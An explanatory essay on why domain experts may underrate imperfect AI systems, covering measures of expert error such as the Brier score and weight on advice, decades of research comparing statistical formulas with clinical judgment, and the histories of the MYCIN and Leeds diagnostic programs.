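# Why domain experts underrate imperfect AI systems, and what it means for capability assessment

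## What it means to underrate an AI system

To underrate an AI system is to judge its performance to be lower than its measured performance on the same tasks. A domain expert is a person skilled in the field where the system works, such as a radiologist if it reads scans or a mathematician if it writes proofs. AI companies, buyers and governments often ask these experts how good a system is at their job, or how good it will soon be, because hardly anyone else can tell a sound diagnosis or proof from one that only looks sound. Many people suspect that the experts' answers are too low, especially for imperfect systems, which make some errors that are obvious to a person, whatever their average accuracy.

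The suspicion that experts underrate such systems is older than modern AI. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces it to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared clinical prediction, in which a person combines the information in their head, with mechanical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines it. The experts whom the formulas had outperformed were sceptical. More recently, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, states as fact that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". That may be true, but nobody can check it without knowing which experts it covers and what they got wrong.

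### Level, standing and future

An expert may have to judge a system's level (how often it is right today), its standing (how it compares with human professionals) or its future (how good it or its successors will be by some date). People often conflate these in conversation, but an expert can be wrong about one without being wrong about the others.

Suppose a system reads 100 X-rays with known answers and gets 80 right. The average specialist gets 72 and the best gets 90. A radiologist who guesses that the system gets 65 has underestimated its level by 15 points. If she knows how well her colleagues do, she has also misjudged its standing, placing it 7 points below the average specialist when it is 8 points above. A colleague who calls the system "worse than the best of us" is right, even if he sounds dismissive. Another radiologist might guess the system's level correctly but misjudge its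 standing because she thinks the average specialist gets 88. Someone could also be right about all of today's numbers but expect next year's successor to get 82 when it will get 93.

The measured score also has sampling error. If a system succeeds on 80 of 100 cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A guess of 76% is therefore too close to the measured score to show that an expert underrated the system, but a guess of 65% is nearly four standard errors below it, which sampling error is unlikely to explain.

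In real tests too, an AI system can have a low level and a high standing. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test of troubleshooting virology experiments on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though each answered questions chosen to suit their own speciality. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on matched sets of questions. A virologist who said that o3 got most of the questions wrong would have been right about its level, but badly wrong about its standing if she concluded that it was no match for a virologist.

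A system's standing relative to people also depends on which cases are tested. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to an early ChatGPT model and to people paid for correct answers. The model got 82% right and the people 67%. But they could select a set of problems easy for people, on which people scored 78% and the model 66%, and a hard set, on which the model scored 66% and people 23%. An expert who has mostly watched a system handle the easy cases could judge its standing accurately for those cases and be wrong about the job as a whole.

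Mistakes about what AI can do now lead to mistakes in forecasting what it will do later. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate probability forecasts. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the same troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, but o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Part of the error may have been about what AI could already do at the time of the survey, rather than its future progress, because SecureBio's testing showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, already beat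 the median virologist.

### Measuring the error

The simplest measure is the expert's estimate minus the measured score. For the radiologist above, it is 65 − 80 = −15, and a negative number means underrating. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the same idea with α, the system's true capability, and α̂ (alpha-hat), the capability a person perceives. Its model allows both α̂ < α and α̂ > α. Users can't observe α directly, so they infer it from limited experience and their existing beliefs about AI.

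A measure of underrating has to record whether each estimate was too low or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, with the scores that AI systems reached by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 20 points too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks, 7 points too high on a set of programming tasks, and within a point of the result on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Averaging only the sizes of these errors would show that forecasters make mistakes, but not whether they tend to guess too low or too high.

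When an expert forecasts an event, we can measure underrating by the probability the expert gave to what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results from a 2022 forecasting tournament, a contest in which people put probabilities on future events and are scored later. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. One such forecast proves little, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Several low probabilities that all err toward slow progress are harder to attribute to chance. But misses on AI questions tend to share a cause, since one unexpected advance can upset several forecasts at once, so four misses may not be much stronger evidence than one.

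A third measure looks at behaviour. Give someone a question, let them answer, show them a machine's answer and let them revise. The weight on advice is the distance they moved divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight on advice = (revised answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Say a person guesses that the stranger in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, sees an estimate of 163 and moves to 149. He has moved 6 of the 20 pounds towards the estimate, giving it a weight of 30%, which is about typical. Logg and colleagues report that people usually move 30 to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, when a single randomly chosen adviser generally deserves 50%. A more accurate adviser deserves more. If the person's and the machine's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight for the machine's estimate is the person's error variance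 divided by the sum of both variances. A machine with half the person's error variance should therefore get a weight of two thirds.

However, experts who give little weight to a machine's advice may be reluctant to take advice from any source. When Logg and colleagues tested 70 US national security professionals, the professionals gave little weight to advice whether it was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from other people. They were less open to advice than a lay sample, which made them less accurate. An experiment can distinguish a low opinion of machines from a general reluctance to take advice only if it offers the same advice under both labels.

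### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance on a hundred occasions, it should happen on about seventy of them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster had put the chance below 20%, which is consistent with the forecasts, but only half the time when he had put it at 80% or more.

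Brier also proposed the score that now carries his name. For each possible outcome, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, square the result, and add up. Suppose two experts forecast whether a system will beat the average specialist by the end of the year, one saying 20% and the other 70%, and it does:

(0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28

(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

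Brier scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. Many authors count only one of the two squares, which halves every figure, so scores from different publications may not be comparable until the reader knows which version each used.

A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score by announcing the probability she believes. In the one-square version, if she believes the chance is p but announces f, her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f = p. A Brier score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's worked example, ten forecasts had a combined score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another could have scored 0.42 by announcing 30% every time.

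Both tools can miss underrating. The Brier score doesn't show the direction of an error, so a forecaster who says 20% before a success and one who says 80% before a failure both get 1.28. Good results over a mixed set of questions can also hide a bias on one subject. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate over the questions with known outcomes, which ranged from nuclear weapons to hydrogen prices. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that on four questions about AI benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for domain experts.

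### Judging a system and using it

Our radiologist might put the system at exactly 80, rank it correctly among her colleagues, and still refuse to have it in her department. Perhaps the hospital would be liable for its mistakes. The licence may cost more than the errors the system would prevent, or opening a second program may add five minutes to every scan. She may believe that frightened patients deserve to get their answer from a person. These reasons are debatable, but none is an estimate of accuracy, so a low rate of use is weak evidence that experts underrate a system.

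Low use of an AI system is weak evidence that people think poorly of it. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expecting parents some failed answers from a chatbot for parenting questions, recorded what they then believed about its performance, and offered them a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. In the group that saw the more understandable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, but only 3.3% went on to use it. Someone who looked only at use would have taken nearly the whole group for sceptics. Logg and colleagues note that people can also recognise that another judgment is more likely to be right and still follow their own.

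Using a tool doesn't show that experts rate it highly either, since a clinic can require its staff to use a tool they think little of. The reasons experts give for their decisions may also be misleading, because it is more comfortable to cite liability than to admit doubt or pride. The practical remedy is to ask experts first how many of a given set of 100 cases the tool will get right, and then ask separately whether they would use it.

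### Which experts

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock wondered what "expert" could mean when, in the 1980s, he found highly credentialed analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going. In writing about AI, the word covers at least three groups. Domain experts know the work in their field. AI researchers are experts in building or studying AI systems. Superforecasters may know neither subject in depth, but they have practice in turning scattered evidence into a probability. For example, a virologist knows why an experiment fails but may never have tried the latest model, while an AI researcher may use that model daily and have no idea how hard the experiment is.

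The literature mixes different kinds of experts. Much of the evidence that "experts" misjudge AI comes from surveys of AI researchers, such as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the experts are ten people whom the forecasting platform Metaculus hired for their past results. The paper reports that they easily outperformed o3, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352. But 0.0225 is their median over 157 questions. Their mean was 0.1573, so if o3's figure is a mean, as Brier scores usually are, the experts did slightly worse.

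These distinctions affect what we can conclude from the evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own area, a weakness that would also appear on questions unrelated to AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This ranking is good evidence that most people underrated AI progress, but it has no separate groups for radiologists, lawyers or virologists, so it provides almost no evidence about whether knowing a field makes the error worse.

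### Is there a bias, and whose is it?

The claim that domain experts underrate AI systems raises three questions. The first is whether their estimates fall below measured performance more often, and by more, than chance would produce. The second is whether this error is larger in domain experts than in other people who answer the same questions. The third is whether it grows when systems improve fast.

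Experts' forecasts about AI in biology have been wrong in both directions, so we can't assume that experts underrate it. The specialists who expected AI to take until after 2030 to match top virologists were much too pessimistic. But in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked what share of novices with AI help would complete three laboratory tasks. The median virologist said 40% and the median superforecaster 16%, while the true figure was 5.2%. The virologists overestimated the most, but there were only 17 of them, and they also overestimated novices who had the internet but no AI (30% against 6.6%), so a good part of their error was about beginners rather than AI.

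Rapid progress in AI makes underrating harder to identify, because an expert's judgment may simply be out of date. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It asked how long a software task, in hours of skilled human work, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4. On May 8, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours. An expert who judged a system accurately in April could therefore be far too low by June without any prejudice against machines. A single survey can't distinguish this lag from underrating. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the expert about the version she used and compare her answer with that version's score.

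## Statistical formulas against clinical judgment

Statistical formulas don't change, so lag can't explain a low opinion of them. That makes the research on them, which is much older than the research on AI, a good place to look for underrating. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl compared clinical and mechanical prediction, two ways of combining information. Either can use any kind of information. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn", and a psychiatrist can interpret test scores by intuition.

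Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes some of the early ones. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and type of crime, were in each parolee's favour. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting which parolees would succeed but much worse at predicting which would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin had counsellors predict the grades of new college students. His formula used only each student's school record and aptitude test score. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades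 about as well as the formula did, but the formula explained 8% more of the variation in men's grades.

The gap was much larger in Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman's scale added up 30 items, with weights chosen by judgment from earlier research. It correctly predicted the outcome for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff. Some of the 30 items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. So the staff's impressions may have had some predictive value, but they were more useful when added up by rule.

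The clinicians did not clearly beat the formula in any of the 20 or so studies. Meehl had counted one study as a win for them, but a later check of its statistics changed the result to a tie.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinical prediction. Grove and Meehl had already reported that the formula won in 64 of the studies (47%), clinicians won in 8 (6%), and 64 (47%) were draws. A win required a gap at least as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. Other analyses of the same studies put the formula's share of clear wins as low as 33%.

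The studies had to be in English, date from the 1920s or later, and concern health or human behaviour. Both methods had to make predictions about the same people. The formula could never use information that the clinician lacked, though in most of the studies the clinician had more information. Grove and his co-authors left out some comparisons in which only the clinicians could skip difficult cases. They also left out studies that reported "no significant difference" without giving the accuracy of each method, which probably removed some draws.

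The eight studies that favored clinicians had no obvious subject or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the clinicians having more information than the formula. Training and experience made little difference to how well clinicians did against the formula.

Grove and Meehl say that draws should count in the formula's favour because it is cheaper. That makes sense for a hospital's budget, but not for judging whether experts underrate formulas, because a clinician in a drawn study would have been right to say that the formula was no better than she was. The 136 studies do contradict the stronger opinion that clinicians are clearly better, which held in only 6% of them.

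Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the most stringent set of comparisons, statistical methods increased accuracy by 13%. Accuracy varied with the type of prediction, the setting where the data were gathered, the type of formula and the amount of information available.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013) covers 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues matched the information available to the formulas and the human judges as closely as they could, and excluded formulas whose inputs the original researchers had picked after seeing which ones worked. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

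| Outcome | Formula | Formula, strictest correction | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The corrections are necessary because a formula fitted to one group of people partly reflects that group's quirks, so it predicts less well for a new group. The strictest correction, which estimates how the same weights would do on new people, removes the formula's advantage for two of the five outcomes. For job performance, the advantage remains large. Before any correction, the formula predicted better in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 graduate students, where faculty ratings predicted success better (0.74) than a weighted sum did (0.54).

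### Why a crude formula can win

It may seem odd that adding up a few numbers can beat someone who has the same numbers, an interview and twenty years of experience. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, helps to explain it. In this model a judge looks at the future through a "lens" of cues, such as test scores or symptoms. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the real outcomes and another to the judge's predictions, and then calculate four correlations:

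- Re, predictability: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the outcome.
- Rs, consistency: how closely the judge's predictions track the weighted sum fitted to them. A judge who gives interviews more weight for one applicant than for the next has a lower Rs.
- G, the match between the two weighted sums: how close the judge's typical weights are to the best ones.
- C, unmodelled knowledge: whether the judge's departures from her own weighted sum track the part of the outcome that the best weighted sum fails to predict.

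The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes, is then

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

and if unmodelled knowledge adds nothing (C = 0), this is just G × Re × Rs.

Suppose that G is 0.95, Re is 0.70 and Rs is 0.75. The judge's accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.50. A weighted sum fitted to her predictions has the same slightly wrong weights but applies them the same way every time, so Rs rises to 1 and accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67. The best possible weighted sum would reach 0.70. Of the 0.20 gap between that and the judge's accuracy, 0.17 comes from her inconsistency and about 0.03 from her imperfect weights.

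Inconsistency would be harmless if the judge departed from her usual weights for good reasons. In this example, she would need a C of about 0.35 to predict as well as the model of herself. But Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small, citing Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis of lens model studies. Averaging the predictions of several judges also helps, because their inconsistencies partly cancel.

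In 1970, Lewis Goldberg showed that a formula fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. Twenty-nine clinicians had rated whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, based on the patients' scores on a personality test. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings without using the true diagnoses. According to Grove and Meehl, each formula predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician whose ratings it was fitted to. The improvement was small, but it recurred in 15 studies of various tasks.

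In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that imitating the expert may be unnecessary, since weights chosen at random did as well as weights modelled on the judge. Equal weights also work surprisingly well, as long as each cue points in the right direction. Suppose two uncorrelated cues are measured on the same scale, and the best formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. The correlation between that formula's sum and an equally weighted sum is (2 + 1) / (√5 × √2) = 0.95. Equal weights therefore keep 95% of the best formula's accuracy, and more if the cues are positively correlated.

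So the expert contributes a lot by knowing which cues matter and in which direction, but little by adjusting their weights from case to case. But in the 136 studies, formulas with fitted weights did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well. If one score runs from 0 to 500 and another from 0 to 5, the second barely affects their sum.

### The broken leg

The best-known argument for overriding a formula comes from Meehl himself. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but we then learn that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Clinicians argued that their patients' cases are full of similar facts, each too rare for a formula to include but decisive when it occurs.

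Whether this helps depends on how often the overridden predictions were wrong. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes/no predictions, 80 of them correct, and a clinician overrides 15. With only two possible answers, every override either fixes an error or creates one. If 6 of the 15 predictions were wrong, she fixes 6 and spoils 9, and accuracy drops from 80% to 77%. In general, if she overrides m predictions and a share w of them were wrong, the number of correct predictions changes by

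mw − m(1 − w) = m(2w − 1)

which is positive only if w is more than one half. That is a demanding standard. This formula is wrong 20% of the time, so the clinician has to pick out cases where it is wrong more than two and a half times as often as usual. If it were wrong 5% of the time, she would need cases where it is wrong more than ten times as often as usual.

The threshold of one half assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, changing a "no" to a "yes" is worthwhile whenever the formula's "no" has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the prediction is a number rather than a yes or no, the clinician can adjust it slightly instead of reversing it.

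Grove and Meehl infer that real overrides usually fail. If clinicians were right in most of the cases where they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, and the studies show that they are not. But Grove and Meehl recognise that many disagreements come from ordinary inconsistency rather than deliberate overrides. Clinicians might be right about real broken legs and lose the benefit through inconsistency in other cases. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated overrides from inconsistency. They advised clinicians to override rarely, and to remember that the broken leg is such a clear case because nobody doubts that the leg is broken or that a man in a hip cast will stay at home.

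Some evidence from medicine shows what happens when clinicians can see a rule's answer and depart from it. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found five comparisons between a rule alone and clinicians with access to a rule. The clinicians did better in two, the rule did better in two, and one was about even. Among 830 patients with suspected appendicitis, clinicians who knew the score missed almost no cases, while the score alone would have missed 10%, with a similar rate of false alarms. Among 1,002 patients with a suspected clot in a leg vein, the clinicians made many more errors in total. The published percentages imply that they caught about four more clots than the rule but raised nearly 300 more false alarms. Whether the extra false alarms were justified depends on how dangerous a missed clot is. These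 totals also mix deliberate overrides with inconsistency, so they can't settle the question that Grove and Meehl left open.

### Why clinicians were not persuaded

Dawes, David Faust and Meehl made the case for formulas to a wider audience in the journal *Science* in 1989, but most practitioners did not change their methods. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1987 survey of people who assessed job candidates individually, in which only 2% used purely mechanical methods, though close to half combined mechanical methods with judgment.

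Grove and Meehl answer 17 objections they had heard from clinicians. One is that statistics describe groups, whereas a clinician deals with a unique person. They reply that a patient considering an operation wants to know how often it works and how often it kills, and would not be happy with a surgeon who refused to answer because every patient is unique. Another objection, made by individual clinicians, is that the formula may beat the average clinician but would not beat them. Grove and Meehl reply that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, someone who claims to be one of them needs a track record to prove it.

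A stronger objection is that a formula from one clinic may not work in another. Grove and Meehl admit that it will lose some accuracy, but they doubt that it will become less accurate than the local staff, who also learned their habits of judgment elsewhere. They add that anyone can check this by having a clerk record the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred ordinary cases.

Few clinics kept such records for their clinicians either, and this may be the most important reason for the disagreement. Clinicians often don't find out how their predictions turned out. A parole board that keeps a man in prison never learns whether he would have reoffended, and a dean never sees how the applicants she rejected would have done. Confidence is a poor substitute for a record, since *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* reports a correlation of only 0.15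 between confidence and accuracy. A clinician who doesn't know how often she is right can easily misjudge how a formula compares with her, even if she is right about how accurate the formula is.

Clinicians objected that with proper feedback they would outperform the formula. Goldberg tested something close to this in 1965. Over 861 trials, he told judges immediately after each judgment whether they had been right. They still did not come near the accuracy of a formula that weighted four variables equally. In the wider set of studies, feedback sometimes brought the weaker clinicians closer to the better ones, but the better ones still did not outperform the formula. Grove and Meehl point out that feedback can also improve the formula.

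They suggest that the motives included fear of losing work, professional pride, attachment to theories and a general dislike of being outdone by computers. But they think the biggest cause was poor scientific education, and that many psychologists didn't know anyone had made these comparisons. This is informed speculation by two committed advocates of formulas, who measured none of these motives. The meta-analyses record how accurate the formulas were, not how accurate clinicians thought the formulas were. So this literature shows that many clinicians overrated their own judgment, at least relative to a formula, but not by how much. Experiments on algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even when an algorithm is more accurate, later tested some of these motives directly.

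### Where clinicians held their own

The best evidence that formulas are not generally superior to clinical judgment comes from medical diagnosis. Sanders and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, fractures, throat infections and appendicitis. To be included, a study had to measure accuracy against a current and objective reference standard, which is the answer taken as correct. The rule and the clinician also had to assess the same patients at about the same point, and those patients had to come from a different population than the one used to develop the rule.

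They compared the methods on two measures: how many patients each cleared of the disease (more is better) and how many of those patients actually had it (fewer is better). No rule did significantly better than clinicians on both measures in any comparison. Their figures imply that, in the 41 comparisons with clinicians who did not have the rule's result, the rule was better on one measure and no worse on the other in 7. Clinicians had that advantage in 14, including one in which they were better on both. The two were even in 16, and each was better on one measure in the remaining 4. In the older literature, by contrast, formulas came out ahead by 64 to 8.

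Comparing a rule with a doctor often reveals a trade-off, because the two may have different thresholds for suspicion. In a study of 8,138 emergency patients with a possible clot in the lung, one rule cleared 24% of them and the doctors cleared 67%. The rule would have missed roughly 20 clots and the doctors about 160, but the rule would also have sent some 3,500 more people for further tests, so neither was simply more accurate. A doctor who calls the rule far too cautious and one who praises it for missing almost nothing could both be right.

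Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the review's 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. A common problem was that researchers may have known the diagnosis when they applied the rule. This would tend to favour the rule, so it makes the clinicians' results more impressive. Other problems favour the clinicians. Many filled in a structured form, which may have made them more careful than usual, and in the ankle studies they probably knew that patients could get an X-ray anyway, which made it easier to say that nothing was broken. In a French randomised trial, by contrast, emergency doctors using their own judgment ordered X-rays for 99.6% of patients with ankle injuries, compared with 79% when they applied the rule. Some of the draws are also weak evidence, because one study had only 18 patients, 3 of them with fractures.

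Even so, there are good reasons to expect doctors to be better at diagnosis than parole boards are at predicting crime. Doctors are judging something already present in a patient they can examine, and a scan or laboratory test often soon shows whether they were right. Some diagnostic rules also depend on doctors' judgment. The Wells score for lung clots, for example, includes the doctor's opinion on whether another diagnosis is more likely.

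Doctors who doubted that clinical prediction rules would outperform them were mostly right about accuracy, but a rule that is no more accurate than a doctor can still be useful. *Clinical prediction rules for assisting diagnosis* (Sanders, 2016) found that care with such rules reduced antibiotic prescribing for sore throats and improved early discharge for patients with chest pain, but brought no such improvement for children with fever.

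### From formulas to AI

The arithmetic of overriding applies to any system that answers yes or no, including a neural network that looks for tumours. It applies differently to open-ended work, where the expert and the system can both be wrong. A mathematician who rejects an AI's faulty proof, for example, may replace it with a faulty proof of her own. In such work, overriding helps only if the expert is right more often than the system when they disagree.

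The lens model's explanation for why formulas win is less useful for modern AI. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, but a language model may answer the same question differently on two attempts and so have a consistency below 1. The worry that a formula from elsewhere won't work locally is also harder to dismiss for a general chatbot asked for a diagnosis, because it has no fixed list of cues and often no track record on similar patients. Each AI system therefore needs to be tested on the same cases as the experts, because the long record of simple formulas beating experts is not a reason to trust it.

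The formulas only combined information that people had collected. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. A modern AI system can also do some of the collecting, such as reading the scan or the patient's notes, and the older studies provide little evidence of how well a machine does that. But a system that reads the notes can also take the broken leg into account. To justify overriding it, an expert needs a fact that the system didn't have, or a good reason to think that it misjudged a fact it did have.

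If missing feedback is a main cause of underrating, experts should be worst at judging how AI compares with them in fields where they rarely learn how their decisions turned out, such as hiring, parole and psychotherapy. Programmers should judge this more accurately, because they can run their code and see within seconds whether it works.

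## Why accurate expert systems went unused

The formulas that beat clinicians mostly just added up a few numbers. In the 1970s, AI researchers began to build programs that reasoned about a case using hundreds of rules supplied by specialists. Some did as well as specialists in careful tests, but doctors hardly used them. The histories of the individual programs mostly suggest reasons other than doctors underrating them.

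An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit statements, separate from the part of the program that reasons with them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, contrast this with an ordinary payroll program, which contains many tax rules but can't give tax advice unless someone recodes it. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed to advise doctors on infections, had rules like this one:

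IF the organism is gram-positive (keeps a violet dye), is round, and grows in chains,
THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a specialist's judgment of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN combines them as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82, so each new piece of supporting evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty. MYCIN works backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether the organism is a streptococcus, it looks up the rules that could establish this and asks the doctor about their conditions. The doctor can type WHY to see the reason for a question.

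### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital. For each case, the researchers collected ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, seven from Stanford doctors, one from a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

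| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) where most raters accepted the prescription | Cases (of 10) where the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

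The best of the five faculty specialists got 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, and the 80 ratings covered only ten patients. The study is therefore good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better.

Experts rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions, but they also often disagreed with each other, so a doctor who heard only the rejection rate might have underrated the program. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight raters chose penicillin. The other four would have added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable, so no prescriber could have satisfied all eight.

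The blinding matters too. In an earlier test, on infections of the blood, the raters were not blinded, and Yu and colleagues found the results hard to interpret partly for that reason. In the meningitis study, specialists thought well of MYCIN's advice when they didn't know where it came from, but the study can't show what they would have thought had they known it came from a computer.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

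Doctors never had the chance to reject MYCIN, because its developers decided not to put it into clinical use. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they explain that they expected doctors to find the program unacceptable "for mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance".

The main reason was time. A doctor using MYCIN would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Doctors also had to type, which many were not used to. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* (1978) explains which keys delete a character, a word and a whole line.

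The developers also doubted that doctors wanted help. They had evidence that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choices. Two infectious disease specialists on the project were leaving Stanford, funding for adding knowledge was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on something new. Active research on MYCIN had stopped by late 1978. Over the next five years, a new generation of antibiotics changed how doctors treated many common infections. Nobody updated MYCIN's rules, so a doctor in 1983 would have been right to distrust its advice, regardless of its score in 1979.

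The same group then built ONCOCIN, which helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic follow experimental chemotherapy plans. This time they studied the clinic's routine first. Doctors already filled in a paper form at each visit, and ONCOCIN put that form on a screen. Using it took five to seven minutes, and doctors could skip questions. It went into limited use in May 1981.

### The Leeds program in eight hospitals

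Doctors did use a program that the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues built at the University of Leeds to diagnose acute abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each of seven diagnoses from the patient's symptoms and the records of earlier patients, rather than from specialists' rules.

In 1971 the Leeds team ran its diagnostic program on 304 emergency patients without showing the doctors its answers. The program's top diagnosis was correct for 91.8% of them, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. That doctor often examined the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. Following the program would have led to 6 unnecessary operations for suspected appendicitis, while the surgeons performed more than 20.

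*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a much larger trial, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients in eight centres. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

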